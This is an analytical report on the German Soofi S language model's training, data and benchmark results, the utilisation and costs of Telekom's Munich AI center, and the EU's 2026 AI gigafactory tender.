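Droste and colleagues report using about 253,000 GPU-hours. Dividing the operations by that time gives 0.56 petaFLOPS per GPU, a quarter of the maximum and well below the 0.9 assumed above. Mixtures of experts often run less efficiently because the GPUs must send fragments to one another whenever the chosen experts are on different chips. The team kept each group of experts within one machine to limit the delay.

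The table applies the measured rate to all 1,040 GPUs in 130 machines. The last row shows a hypothetical mixture-of-experts model of the planned size that uses a tenth of its parameters at a time.

| Model | Active parameters | Fragments | Operations | Days on 1,040 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 100 billion parameters | 100 billion | 10 trillion | 6.0 × 10^24 | 119 |
| Soofi S | 3.2 billion | 26.7 trillion | 5.1 × 10^23 | 10 |
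| Mixture of experts, 100 billion parameters | 10 billion | 26.7 trillion | 1.6 × 10^24 | 32 |

The actual training run lasted 50 days, from March 24 to May 13, 2026, and used up to 512 GPUs, the same number DW gave for one of the center's pods. Running all 512 the whole time would have taken 614,000 GPU-hours, so the team must have paused the training or used far fewer GPUs for much of it. deutschland.de's figure of up to 1,024 GPUs is close to the number Telekom reserved and probably doesn't describe this run.

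If the reservation lasted from the start of March to the end of July, it covered 3.8 million GPU-hours, and the documented run used 7 percent of them. The team also needed GPUs for experiments and for the instruction and reasoning versions, but has not published the total GPU-hours used.

A chip shortage is therefore unlikely to explain the smaller model. The hypothetical mixture of experts would have needed about a fifth of the reserved time, or somewhat more in practice, since a larger model is harder to divide efficiently among machines. The schedule was probably a bigger problem. A dense model with 100 billion parameters, started on March 24, would have finished around July 21, ten days before the grant was due to end. That would have left almost no time to fix mistakes or teach the model to follow instructions.

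At the machines' maximum power, the 253,000 GPU-hours would have used about 450,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, excluding cooling. That is about what 130 households use in a year.

### What the model learned from

The team trained Soofi S in three stages. The first used 20 trillion fragments of varied text. The second used 6.6 trillion fragments from better sources, and for most of this stage the team gradually reduced the size of its adjustments to the parameters. The third used 0.1 trillion fragments, arranged in sequences of about a million, so that the model could handle very long documents.

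German made up 7.2 percent of the mixture in the first stage and 15.3 percent in the second, about 2.4 trillion fragments in total. There was not enough good German text, so the team planned to repeat the best tenth of one web collection more than eight times in the first stage, and it added machine translations of English text. It also licensed 193 million articles from 916 German newspapers and trade publications. Droste and colleagues call the supply of high-quality German data the main bottleneck for further improvement.

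Half of the first-stage mixture was English web text from collections that Nvidia published. Soofi S therefore depends on Nvidia for chips, design, training software and much of its data, although Nvidia cannot take back what the team has already downloaded.

Soofi S is narrower than the model for European languages that Telekom had announced. It is for German and English, with limited French, Italian and Spanish. Its training data includes a lot of program code and mathematics, but the published list of sources has no category for machine readings or production records from German factories. Soofi S is therefore not yet a test of the argument that such data gives Germany an advantage. Fraunhofer is looking for partners to contribute technical drawings, 3D models and sensor data to later development.

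### How it compares with other open models

Droste and colleagues compared Soofi S with 15 other models whose weights (trained parameters) can be downloaded. All were base models, meaning they had not yet been trained as assistants. The table gives scores in percent for the most relevant ones.

| Model | Origin | English average | German average | German proficiency | German competition math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
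| Soofi S | Germany | 77.3 | 85.3 | 88.8 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | China | 81.3 | 87.6 | 94.0 | 76.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | US | 79.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 | 65.6 |
| Ministral 3 14B | France | 77.8 | 84.3 | 89.5 | 55.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | US | 76.7 | 80.7 | 73.7 | 58.1 |
| Apertus 70B | Switzerland | 71.1 | 79.4 | 81.2 | 29.0 |
| EuroLLM 22B | Europe | 68.9 | 76.7 | 78.2 | 28.4 |

Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is about the same size as Soofi S, also uses about 3 billion parameters at a time, and beats it in all four columns, including German proficiency. The statement by deutschland.de that Soofi S did better than similar models on German tasks is therefore wrong for the most obvious competitor. Soofi S generated 1.9 times as many fragments per second as Qwen in the 40,000-fragment test, but Nemotron is just as fast as Soofi S because it has the same design.

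The consortium advertises that Soofi S outperforms every "European sovereign baseline" in the comparison. Soofi S does have higher average scores than Apertus and EuroLLM, but the category leaves out Ministral, a French model that is about as good. The comparison includes no model with more than 70 billion parameters, which rules out the largest Chinese open models, such as DeepSeek's.

The comparison with Nemotron is the most informative because the two models differ mainly in their training data. Soofi S scored 4.6 points higher on the German average and no lower on the English one, a sign that the extra German text helped.

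Some of the scores should be read with caution. The team deliberately trained the model on reworded practice questions from 25 standard tests. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reported that in July 2026, outsiders who examined the published data also found questions from the actual test set of GPQA, a science benchmark. GPQA has only one set of questions, which is labeled "train" on Hugging Face, so the team's program, which selected data by label, included it. The team had not noticed because the model's score rose gradually, from 32.3 to 43.4. It removed GPQA from the results for all the models.

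Soofi S may also have benefited from familiar questions in programming. It scored 73.8 on HumanEval, an old and widely copied test, ahead of Nemotron (72.2) and Qwen (67.1). On LBPP, a newer test meant to avoid questions that models have already seen, it scored 31.0, behind both.

### Whether Germany needed its own model

Bienert's main argument is about dependence. *AI made in Germany* reported that in mid-June 2026, the week Soofi S came out, the US government blocked foreign companies' access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 overnight. Bienert called this a wake-up call. The block is a strong argument against relying entirely on a model that runs on an American company's servers.

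Dependence on foreign AI is a weak argument for training a new model. A manufacturer that has downloaded Qwen can run it on its own computers or in Munich, where neither the US nor the Chinese government can switch it off and no data goes to Alibaba. The manufacturer could lose access to the next version if Alibaba stopped publishing its models. That would become a problem after a year or two because models improve quickly, but Soofi protects against it only if someone keeps paying for new versions of Soofi.

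Transparency is another argument for Soofi. *AI made in Germany* points out that users of DeepSeek can't know what may have been censored, because its training data is not public. By contrast, outsiders can obtain about 99 percent of the data for Soofi S, with licensed newspaper articles as the main exception. Nobody could have discovered the GPQA questions in that data if it had been secret. This transparency might matter to a ministry or a school, though perhaps not to a machine builder that wants summaries of maintenance manuals.

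Continuing to train an existing open model on German text would have been cheaper. Nemotron would have been a natural choice, since Nvidia has published much of its training data. This might have achieved most of the improvement in German with a fraction of the computing. But the researchers would have learned less about training a large model from scratch, and Nicolas Flores-Herr of Fraunhofer IAIS named keeping talented people in Germany as one of the project's purposes. The value of that experience is hard to estimate, but at an assumed €4 per GPU-hour, the final training run would have cost only about €1 million, a twentieth of the grant.

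Private companies are also releasing open models for German. On October 3, 2026, the German company Aleph Alpha published Kolibri, which has 78 billion parameters and uses about 3.5 billion at a time. Kumar's *Aleph Alpha Kolibri* (2026) reports that the company trained it from scratch in Germany and Finland and released it under a license that permits commercial use. According to LeMagIT's *Kolibri* (2026), it is not the strongest open reasoning model, but its German, its compliance with European law and its efficiency are advantages.

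Kolibri is much closer to Soofi's original size goal than Soofi S is. However, VentureBeat's *Cohere cracks lossless quantization and native citations with first full Apache 2.0* reported that Aleph Alpha has announced a merger with the Canadian company Cohere, so decisions about Kolibri's successors may not be made in Germany. A public consortium like Soofi's can't be bought in this way, but its funding can run out.

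At €20 million, Soofi is easier to justify as a way to do research and train specialists than as a product that companies need. Fraunhofer still plans larger models, which would need funding beyond the original grant. That funding would be easier to justify if the industrial partners now testing Soofi S found tasks that it does better than Qwen or Kolibri.

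## From one third in use to sold out, February to November 2026

Customers were using over a third of the Munich center's capacity when it opened in February 2026, according to Deutsche Telekom's *Germany's first AI factory for industry*. In *From talking to taking action*, Abolhassan (2026) put the figure at 50 percent on May 12. By early September it was more than 60 percent, according to the stock market report *Deutsche Telekom-Aktie* (2026). Bernhard reported that Abolhassan told a Munich press conference on November 9, "We are sold out."

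Telekom did not explain what it was counting, so the apparent pattern in these figures, a steady rise and then a jump of up to 40 percentage points in two months, may be wrong.

### Booked chips and busy chips

All reserved chips could count as "sold", including idle ones. Soofi's documented training run probably used only about 7 percent of the GPU-hours that Telekom had reserved for the project, though other Soofi work used some of the rest.

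Telekom's income depends mostly on bookings. The number of chips in use matters more for the political argument that Germany is short of computing power, because a company may book more capacity than it needs for fear of getting none later.

It is also unclear what total the percentages refer to. The computer rooms were far from complete at the opening. If Telekom had installed only half of the chips by then and meant a third of those, customers were using about a sixth of the planned center.

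The German news agency dpa opened its November report, published by Ostfriesen-Zeitung, by saying that the center was fully used shortly after its launch. This conflicts with the September figure, according to which more than a third of the capacity could still have been free seven months after the launch.

The likely cause is confusion about chip names. In May, Tim Höttges said that the Blackwell GPUs were "fully utilised" and that Telekom was thinking about doubling, according to TelecomTV's *DT CEO*. But all the GPUs in Munich are Blackwell chips, including the RTX PRO cards. MarketBeat's *Deutsche Telekom Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026) states more clearly that the B200s had sold out and RTX utilization was about 40 percent, so Höttges must have meant only the B200s.

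That version also casts doubt on the estimate of about 7,200 B200s derived from DW's description of the pods. If the center had that many and all were in use, they alone would have put utilization at 72 percent, and Telekom would hardly have advertised "more than 60" in September. Either the center has fewer B200s, or the September figure includes only chips in use and the B200s were booked but not in use.

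"Sold out" in November may not cover every chip either. At the same press conference, Abolhassan said that the other class of cards was harder to sell, and Telekom probably didn't find customers for thousands of them in two months. More likely, it had sold all the chips that customers were asking for. However, Abolhassan may have been describing past difficulties, and dpa reported that the whole first stage was in full use.

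### The expansion

Telekom decided to expand while part of the center was still available. In May, TelcoTitans' *DT mulls Munich AI Factory expansion as customers soak up capacity* reported that Höttges was considering an expansion because the Blackwell capacity had sold out. Deutsche Telekom's *Digital X 2026* reports that Maximilian Ahrens, the head of the subsidiary T-Digital, said at the Digital X event in September that there was "real demand" and that Telekom was therefore continuing to expand. Expanding before the center was full makes sense if the remaining chips were mostly RTX cards, which can't replace B200s for training a large model.

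On November 9 Höttges announced that Telekom will spend just under €250 million on Nvidia B300 chips, double the number of high-performance chips, and raise the center's power to 20 megawatts. Bernhard noted that Telekom did not say how many chips it would add or when they would arrive. Telekom is already planning a third step, which presumably needs another building, since Höttges also said that this expansion would fill the Tucherpark.

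### What €250 million buys

If "double" means 10,000 more chips, each would cost €25,000, which is below ordinary prices. In 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the price of a Blackwell chip at $30,000 to $40,000, or about €26,000 to €35,000 at $1.15 per euro. In 2025 dealers asked around half a million dollars for a DGX B200, or about €54,000 for each of its eight GPUs. Telekom can surely negotiate a discount, but the B300 is newer than the B200, and the chips also need a network.

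The table shows what the announced sum would mean for different numbers of chips, assuming that a B300 and its share of the server draw about 1.8 kilowatts, like a B200.

| Chips added | Cost per chip | Power, without cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (all GPUs doubled) | €25,000 | 18 MW |
| 7,200 (B200s doubled, by the pod estimate) | €35,000 | 13 MW |
| 4,000 | €62,500 | 7 MW |
| 2,800 (what 5 MW can supply) | €89,000 | 5 MW |

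The row with 4,000 chips fits best because its cost is close to the price of a complete machine plus some networking. It also fits the utilization figures, since 4,000 B200s in full use and 6,000 RTX cards at 40 percent would put the center at 64 percent, consistent with "more than 60". Abolhassan's lower figure in May could date from a podcast recorded around the Hannover trade fair in April, before the last B200s were sold.

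The power figures fit less well, because 4,000 B300s need 7 megawatts before cooling and the announced increase is about 5. But the 15 megawatts given for the first stage was an upper limit, and the machines rarely all run at full power. A first stage with 6,000 RTX cards would also need less electricity than one made up mostly of B200s.

So Telekom is probably doubling the B200-class chips and leaving the RTX cards as they are, which would bring the center to about 14,000 GPUs, not 20,000. It would still gain a lot of computing power, because a B300 does several times as much AI work as an RTX card and has about 60 percent more memory than a B200.

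Another possibility is that the €250 million is only part of the cost. Telekom may be leasing some of the chips, or Nvidia may be contributing them, as Höttges suggested it did for the first stage. The sum probably includes little construction. On opening day, heise online estimated the power supply and cooling capacity at 15 to 20 megawatts, so most of the electrical and cooling equipment for the second stage may have been in place by then.

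### What an hour on a GPU costs

A provider has to earn back its investment before the chips become outdated. Taking the €1 billion for the first stage at face value and assuming that the equipment lasts five years, the cost per GPU-hour is

€1,000,000,000 ÷ (10,000 GPUs × 5 years × 8,760 hours) ≈ €2.28.

This applies only if customers rent every GPU around the clock. If they rent 60 percent of the hours, each rented hour has to bring in €3.81 to recover the same investment.

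The third column of the table adds running costs, based on 1.5 kilowatts per GPU at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, 100 employees who cost €100,000 each a year, and 5 percent interest on an average of half the investment. It leaves out electricity for idle chips, which slightly understates the costs.

| Share of hours rented | Investment only | With electricity, staff and interest |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | €2.28 | €3.00 |
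| 60% | €3.81 | €4.80 |
| 35% | €6.52 | €8.00 |

Electricity adds only 30 cents, even at German prices. Raising utilization from 60 to 100 percent saves six times as much, so finding customers matters far more to Telekom than cheap power.

Telekom gave no hourly price when it announced the opening or the expansion. In 2025, American providers that specialize in GPUs charged roughly $5 to $9 (about €4.30 to €7.80) an hour for a B200 without a long contract. Customers who committed for a year or more paid considerably less. At such prices, a B200 can be profitable at 60 percent utilization but probably not at 35 percent.

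An RTX card rents for much less. Suppose the center has 4,000 B200s renting for €4 an hour each and 6,000 RTX cards at €1.50. Fully rented, it would take in about €220 million a year. The costs in the table come to about €260 million, so Telekom and its partners would lose money. If the €1 billion already includes electricity and staff, they would roughly break even. Both results depend on guesses about the chips and prices, but they suggest that the first stage has no large margin of safety.

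The second stage looks better. If 4,000 B300s cost €250 million, each would need to earn about €1.43 an hour over five years to recover the investment. The building and most of the staff are already there, and customers want this kind of chip.

### How quickly the chips lose value

Five years may be too long to assume. If customers stopped paying a worthwhile price after three years, a center that was always fully rented would have to earn €3.81 an hour, the same as one that was 60 percent rented for five years.

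The chips can run for longer than that, but newer ones do the same work for less money. The H100, from the generation before Blackwell, rented for about $8 an hour at some providers in 2023 and for less than $3 at many by late 2025. If the price of a B200-hour started at €4 and fell by 20 percent a year, it would be €1.64 in the fifth year and average €2.69 over the five years, less than the €3.00 that an hour costs in a full center.

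Telekom can protect itself with long contracts at fixed prices, and in a shortage even old chips keep their value. But it is creating competition for its own B200s, because customers will be able to ask for B300s in the same building when their contracts expire.

### What the accounts disclose

Telekom reports on T-Systems as a separate segment and has listed "AI Cloud" among that segment's businesses since January 2026. However, Deutsche Telekom's *Systems Solutions* (2026), a chapter of the half-year report, gives no revenue or profit for AI Cloud.

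T-Systems' revenue grew by €79 million to €2.1 billion in the first half of 2026, but only €6 million of that growth came from customers outside the Telekom group. If Munich had rented out 45 percent of its GPUs from the opening to the end of June at an average of €2.50 an hour, it would have taken in about €40 million. Either Munich earned less, perhaps because many chips were not yet installed, or T-Systems lost business elsewhere. The first-quarter edition of Deutsche Telekom's *Systems Solutions* (2026) attributes growth in new orders partly to AI Cloud, so customers were signing contracts.

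The €1 billion does not appear in these accounts either. T-Systems' cash investment was €220 million in 2025 and €111 million in the first half of 2026. The total is about a third of €1 billion, and it covers everything the segment buys, including devices for collecting road tolls.

Depreciation is a better test, because it would also rise if T-Systems had bought the chips on credit or leased them long-term. Equipment worth €500 million, written off over five years, would have added about €40 million between February and June. Depreciation for the whole segment rose by €17 million compared with the first half of 2025. Lease costs, calculated from the difference between two published profit figures, rose by about €5 million. This makes it less likely that T-Systems leases the chips, although its slower profit growth had seemed to suggest that it does. Most of the equipment was therefore probably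 either not yet in operation in June or on someone else's books, such as those of Nvidia, Polarise or another part of Telekom.

MarketBeat reported in February that T-Systems was aiming for €200 million in AI-related revenue in 2026. At an average of €2.50 per GPU-hour and 60 percent use, the Munich center would bring in about €120 million from its opening to the end of the year. The target is therefore plausible, but presumably includes consulting and software unrelated to the Munich center.

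On October 5 Telekom held an investor day on AI, where Abolhassan spoke about business customers and Christian Illek about the finances, according to the agenda on Deutsche Telekom's *AI Investor Day* (2026). Quartr's *Deutsche Telekom Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026) puts the company's target for gross savings from its own use of AI at around €2.5 billion through 2030. That is ten times the cost of the Munich expansion, but it is separate from any income from renting out GPUs.

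Telekom can afford to lose money on Munich. Bernhard reports in *Höttges* that the company expects an operating profit of about €47.6 billion for 2026, before depreciation but after lease costs. The expansion costs about half a percent of that. A half-empty center would be much more serious for T-Systems, which earned €427 million by the same measure in 2025.

### Why customers are the hard part

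Abolhassan said in November that an operator could find money, land and even electricity, but that everyone who offers them asks whether it can earn the money back and fill the machines. He called that "sales work".

This seems to contradict the government's data center strategy, which treats grid connections as a major obstacle. The difference is mostly size. Telekom needed up to 20 megawatts in a building that already had a connection, while a new site that needs hundreds of megawatts may have to wait years for one. Macquarie's quick loan to Polarise suggests that money was also easy to find in Munich.

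Abolhassan had a reason to stress sales, because Telekom's long list of business customers is its main advantage over a start-up with the same chips. Still, the cost model supports his point, and so do the RTX cards, which Telekom had the money, space and power to install but could not quickly rent out. But a long customer list does not guarantee growth. Bernhard described Telekom's business with these customers as at a standstill in the third quarter.

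Abolhassan also said that the customer pipeline was so full that he could equip six or seven more floors "without problems". The AI servers now occupy two floors, so the addition would be at least three times their present space. A pipeline normally includes customers who are still negotiating, and some of them may also be talking to other providers. Telekom has committed only to the second stage, which suggests that it doesn't count all this demand as certain.

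### Public opposition

At the November press conference, Katherina Reiche warned against squandering public acceptance of large new facilities, with the American midterm elections in mind. Protests against data centers in the United States had come from all political camps, according to the dpa report in Ostfriesen-Zeitung.

The Munich center avoids many of these conflicts because it is underground, occupies an existing building, and returns its cooling water to the Eisbach. It uses considerable electricity, but far less than an American data center campus.

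This is partly luck with the site, so Munich is weak evidence of whether Germans will accept larger centers. Polarise already faces a petition against its plans for the former transmitter site west of the city. Reiche acknowledged that some concerns are legitimate, while Markus Söder complained at the same event of a "culture of fear". Her approach is more useful to a company that needs a permit, because the company can offer to change its plans for residents who worry about noise or a new power line.

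Telekom's third step will probably need a site where the neighbors can see the construction. The promised waste heat could help persuade them to accept it, but only if Telekom and its partners can point to homes in the Tucherpark that the heat already warms.

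## Europe's AI factories and the gigafactory tender of 2026

For its next large project, Telekom is considering an AI gigafactory, a center several times the size of the one in Munich. The EU opened a tender for up to seven of them on July 30, 2026, through EuroHPC JU, the body that also selects the smaller AI Factories. In November, Tim Höttges said that Telekom's investors could not finance a gigafactory on these terms, and the company had not decided whether to build one.

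### Public supercomputers and private gigafactories

The EU supports AI computing on two levels. The first consists of the 19 AI Factories built around public supercomputers, including JAIF in Jülich, which uses JUPITER, and HammerHAI in Stuttgart. EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), a set of slides for possible bidders, puts total investment in the AI Factories at €2.6 billion, or about €140 million each. A second exascale system after JUPITER, Alice Recoque in France, is due in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

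A gigafactory would cost at least €4 to 5 billion, about thirty times as much as the average AI Factory. A consortium of companies and investors would build it, run it and sell most of its computing time commercially, with the public sector as one of several customers. In that respect it is much more like the Munich center than like JUPITER.

The name "gigafactory" also causes confusion. The new sites will buy AI processors rather than make them, although Shelton (2026) wrote in the DW article *EU aims to build AI gigafactories of its own* that they would "produce advanced AI processors". The American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm have signed letters of intent to supply the bidders.

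### How many chips a gigafactory needs

Two sets of minimum sizes are in circulation. Some accounts from June give 25,000 and 40,000 chips, while the digital policy think tank Open Future gave 75,000 and 100,000 in *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Both are correct, because the tender has two lots and each lot has two phases. The final rules are in EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026):

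| | Lot 1 (medium) | Lot 2 (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Winning consortia | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size, phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size, phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Minimum power, phase 2 | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money per project, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per project, phase 2 | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

The tender states minimum sizes in H100 equivalents, using this older Nvidia chip only as a unit of performance. Bidders are supposed to install the newest chips available, and each type gets a score that converts it into H100s. One B200 has about 2.3 times the theoretical peak performance of an H100 at 16-bit precision, so 33,000 B200s would meet Lot 1's minimum of 75,000 H100 equivalents. The official scores may differ somewhat from this ratio.

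EuroHPC JU derived the final sizes from JUPITER, which it puts at around 24,000 H100 equivalents. EU law requires a gigafactory to have at least three to four times as many advanced chips as the most powerful AI Factory. The minimum is 3.1 times JUPITER for Lot 1 and 4.2 times for Lot 2. A center that stopped after phase 1 of Lot 1 would be about as large as JUPITER, which is too small to meet the EU's definition of a gigafactory.

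The tender's power requirement for phase 2, 120 megawatts, seems high. At 1.8 kilowatts for each B200 and its share of the server, 33,000 B200s would draw about 60 megawatts. EuroHPC JU may want room for later growth or may have based the figure on older chips. Bidders can propose less power if they justify it.

### Where Munich would rank

The number of H100 equivalents in Munich's nearly 10,000 GPUs depends on the mix of chips. An estimate based on the center's pods gives about 7,200 B200s and 2,800 RTX PRO cards, while one based on utilization gives 4,000 and 6,000. An RTX PRO card counts as roughly half an H100. The expansion figures assume that Telekom doubles only the high-performance chips and that a B300 counts the same as a B200, which is about right for 16-bit calculations.

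| Center | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Munich, first stage | 12,000 to 18,000 |
| JUPITER | 24,000 |
| Munich after the expansion | 21,000 to 34,000 |
| Lot 1, phase 1 | 25,000 |
| Lot 2, phase 1 | 40,000 |
| Lot 1, phase 2 | 75,000 |
| Lot 2, phase 2 | 100,000 |

If the Munich cloud were an AI Factory, its first stage would rank behind JUPITER but probably ahead of HammerHAI. After the expansion, it could roughly match JUPITER. The lower figures are more likely because they fit the price of the expansion and the slow sales of the RTX cards.

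The expanded Munich center will also be close in power to the first phase of a medium gigafactory. It will have 20 megawatts, and the tender's rough guide for that phase is 15 to 30. A consortium could therefore start with a building not much larger than the one in the Tucherpark. The second phase is harder because it needs as much power as six such centers, and the Tucherpark is full.

Lot 2 allows a consortium to spread its 100,000 H100 equivalents over several sites in one country, as long as one of them has at least 75,000. According to the June slides, which were not binding, contractors must acquire the chips exclusively for the gigafactory. That would seem to prevent Telekom from counting Munich as a smaller site, since Siemens and others are already renting machines there.

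### Paying in advance for computing time

The EU promises to buy computing time from the gigafactories once they are running, but it will not pay for their construction. In answers published before the tender, EuroHPC JU planned to let bidders choose between this model and an upfront subsidy, but the final tender includes only the purchase model.

A winning consortium signs a six-and-a-half-year framework contract and a first purchase contract. It then has up to 18 months to install the chips for phase 1 and pass a technical audit. Payments begin only after it passes the audit, and they continue for five years. For a medium gigafactory, the EU pays €100 million and member states together pay the same amount, for a total of €40 million a year.

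The EU's purchases may not exceed 17 percent of what the consortium spends on computing equipment, which includes chips, storage, networks and their cooling, but not the building, electricity or staff. Member states must at least match the EU's amount, so the two together normally pay for up to 34 percent of the equipment.

The tender covers three layers of service. Layer 1 is managed access to the hardware, layer 2 is ready-made tools for developers, and layer 3 is finished models that an office can use without AI specialists. In Lot 1, the first contract allots half the purchased time to layers 1 and 2 and half to layer 3. In Lot 2, the split is 60 to 40.

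Bidders also compete on price. They name an hourly rate for each type of chip, and EuroHPC JU converts the rates to a common level of performance. In phase 2, the consortium may not charge more for the same amount of computing than it bid. This protects the public from rising prices and probably carries little risk for bidders as long as newer chips keep making computing cheaper. In a long chip shortage, the consortium would bear the loss.

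A guaranteed customer helps the consortium even if it pays late, because banks lend more readily against a signed contract. The consortium still has to raise the money for the building and chips before the first payment arrives.

### How much of the €30 billion is firm

The Commission announced the tender as a plan for over €30 billion, of which €10 billion would come from the EU and member states and €20 billion from private investors. Only about €1 billion of EU money is firm:

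4 × €100 million + 3 × €200 million = €1 billion.

With the member states' share, that makes €2 billion, or about 7 percent of the headline figure. The other €4 billion from the EU is for phase 2 and depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which the member states have yet to agree on. In its tender, EuroHPC JU calls this amount indicative and adds further conditions, including the creation of a successor to EuroHPC JU.

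The member states' share of the firm funding is less certain than the EU's. On November 5, EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for Lot 1 to give all member states time to finish their budget procedures and submit their commitments, according to *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Evidently, some of the matching €400 million for the four medium sites had not yet been committed.

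The €10 billion is a maximum that the projects may not reach. Because of the 17 percent rule, a large gigafactory would have to spend €5.9 billion on computing equipment to receive the full €1 billion from the EU. That is more than the €4 to 5 billion EuroHPC JU gives as the minimum investment for a whole gigafactory. If a gigafactory cost €5 billion and all of it went on computing equipment, the EU could contribute at most €850 million.

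Adding the public and private sums is also questionable, because the private investors have to finance the whole center first and receive the public money later as payment for a service. The total may therefore overstate what the center costs.

### Höttges's objection

Höttges said at the Munich press conference on November 9 that he was "somewhat disappointed" by the tender, Bernhard reported. He said the original plan had provided for utilization of 30 to 35 percent, but this applied only to the computing part, so an operator could reach 10 to 15 percent at most. He also objected that operators had to reserve 60 percent of their capacity for the public sector, which would leave expensive machines idle. Telekom's investors could not finance that at the moment, he said.

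The 30 to 35 percent must be the 34 percent of equipment costs that the EU and member states together can pay, rounded to a third in the June slides. The share of computing time this money buys can be much smaller.

Suppose a B200 with its part of the server costs €54,000, the dealer price from 2025. The public sector then spends at most 34 percent of that, about €18,400, on computing time over five years. Five years have 43,800 hours. At €4 an hour, the public share of the chip's time is

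€18,400 ÷ (43,800 hours × €4) ≈ 10.5 percent.

At €3 an hour, it is 14 percent. These are plausible prices for a large customer with a long contract, so Höttges's 10 to 15 percent is about right. If networks and storage raise the equipment cost to €70,000 per chip, the range becomes 14 to 18 percent.

Höttges's suggestion that the EU had originally planned more is doubtful, because EuroHPC JU tied the percentage to the cost of computing equipment in its answers before the tender and again in June. Telekom may have hoped for a more generous rule, or Höttges may have been comparing the tender with earlier talks that are not public.

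Utilization is also a slightly misleading measure here because the amount of public money is fixed. If the operator lowered its price to €2 an hour, the authorities would fill 21 percent of the center instead of 10.5 percent, but the operator would earn no more. An investor needs to know that public customers pay back about a third of the cost of the equipment and that other customers have to cover everything else.

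The 60 percent figure is harder to confirm, because the tender's rules on funding, services and minimum requirements do not require operators to keep that share of their capacity free for the public. In Lot 2, 60 percent is the share of the purchased time that goes to the first two layers of service. Höttges may have misunderstood this figure or meant a condition elsewhere in the contract documents.

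A different rule could cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. For exceptionally heavy work, such as training a large model, the operator must try to give public customers priority access to one undivided block of machines. If the authorities buy 12 percent of the year's computing time, they could use 12 percent of the chips all year or ask for 60 percent of them for ten weeks. The second option would displace many commercial customers. However, the rule requires only best efforts and mutual agreement.

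If a 60 percent reserve existed, Höttges would be right about the investors. With 60 percent of the chips set aside and the public paying for only 12.5 percent, an operator could sell at most 52.5 percent of its capacity. In the cost model used above for Munich, each hour sold would then cost about €5.40, compared with €3.00 in a full center. Investors would have little reason to accept that when other providers can sell all their capacity.

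The Commission does not seem to have answered Höttges publicly. The tender contains a partial answer, since it describes the gigafactories as "predominantly industrial" and calls for a limited public role. By that reasoning, an operator that needs the state to fill a third of its machines does not have a strong enough business, but this would not answer the complaint about idle capacity.

Höttges spoke four days after EuroHPC JU had confirmed that the content of the tender documents would stay the same, so he is unlikely to have expected to change them. He may have been addressing the German government instead. The tender lets member states buy more computing time than the EU does, provided they follow state aid rules. If Germany paid twice the EU's share, public purchases would cover 51 percent of the cost of the equipment and, at €3 to €4 an hour, account for 16 to 21 percent of the computing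 time.

### European control, American customers

The tender's sovereignty rules require each gigafactory consortium to have a coordinator that is based in the EU, controlled by EU owners, and leads the project in practice. Staff of the coordinator or the hosting company must do all critical technical work inside the EU. Operating data, including logs and telemetry, must also stay there. Such data could leave the Munich center in an error report.

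The rules become weaker further down the supply chain. Within four years of opening, a gigafactory should run on cloud and AI software under European control. The rules only encourage the use of European chips, and bidders can decide whether those chips are good enough. The coordinator rule would suit Telekom, and so would the hardware rule, because Telekom depends on Nvidia.

The June slides set two contradictory requirements. A gigafactory must be immune to the laws of countries outside the EU, but operators that buy American chips must ensure compliance with any US restrictions on the chips' use, in line with an EU-US trade statement from August 2025. The second requirement will probably apply to every site, because only American chipmakers are known to have signed letters of intent.

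American companies can also be customers. The tender allows hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, to rent part of a gigafactory as "anchor customers" and sell services from it. These services don't have to meet the sovereignty conditions, although the operator must still screen their users. If access for customers from outside the EU could harm European interests, a public oversight body has to approve it.

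Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) argues that this works against the program's purpose, because the customers large enough to make a gigafactory profitable will probably include the companies Europe wants to depend on less. The European AI Forum, a group of AI associations that includes KI Bundesverband, had warned of this in March. Its *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026) asked EuroHPC JU to exclude consortia dominated by hyperscalers and to give European users priority. The coordinator rule largely meets the first request, but the exception for anchor customers goes against the second.

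EuroHPC JU had a practical reason for the exception. If the public sector buys only 10 to 15 percent of the computing time, the operator has to sell the other 85 to 90 percent. One of Germany's largest sales forces took nine months to sell out Munich's capacity of 12,000 to 18,000 H100 equivalents. A medium gigafactory will have at least four times as many, and seven of them will need customers at about the same time. EuroHPC JU therefore asks bidders to explain how they will move from a few large customers to a broader European base, which will depend on demand that does not exist yet.

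### A deadline that kept moving

EuroHPC JU first planned to open the tender in February 2026 or later, and in June it was aiming for early July. The tender opened on July 30, with bids due on November 12. In October, the Commission moved the deadline to December 3 because it had received no bids, as the Spanish news site Economía Digital reported in *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids at that point was unsurprising, because companies usually submit such bids in the last few days and the November deadline was still three weeks away.

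On November 5, EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for Lot 1 to February 4, 2027 and kept the December 3 deadline for Lot 2. It also told bidders that, for technical reasons, it would disregard everything already in the system, so anyone who had submitted early had to resubmit. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reported that the Lot 2 deadline was also extended at the end of November, to December 30. Bidding therefore did not close for either lot on December 3, and there is no list of bidders for the large sites.

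The European AI Forum had predicted the budget problem in its March letter. It asked for more flexible payments because several countries had already adopted their 2026 budgets. The delay of Lot 1 suggests that the Forum was right.

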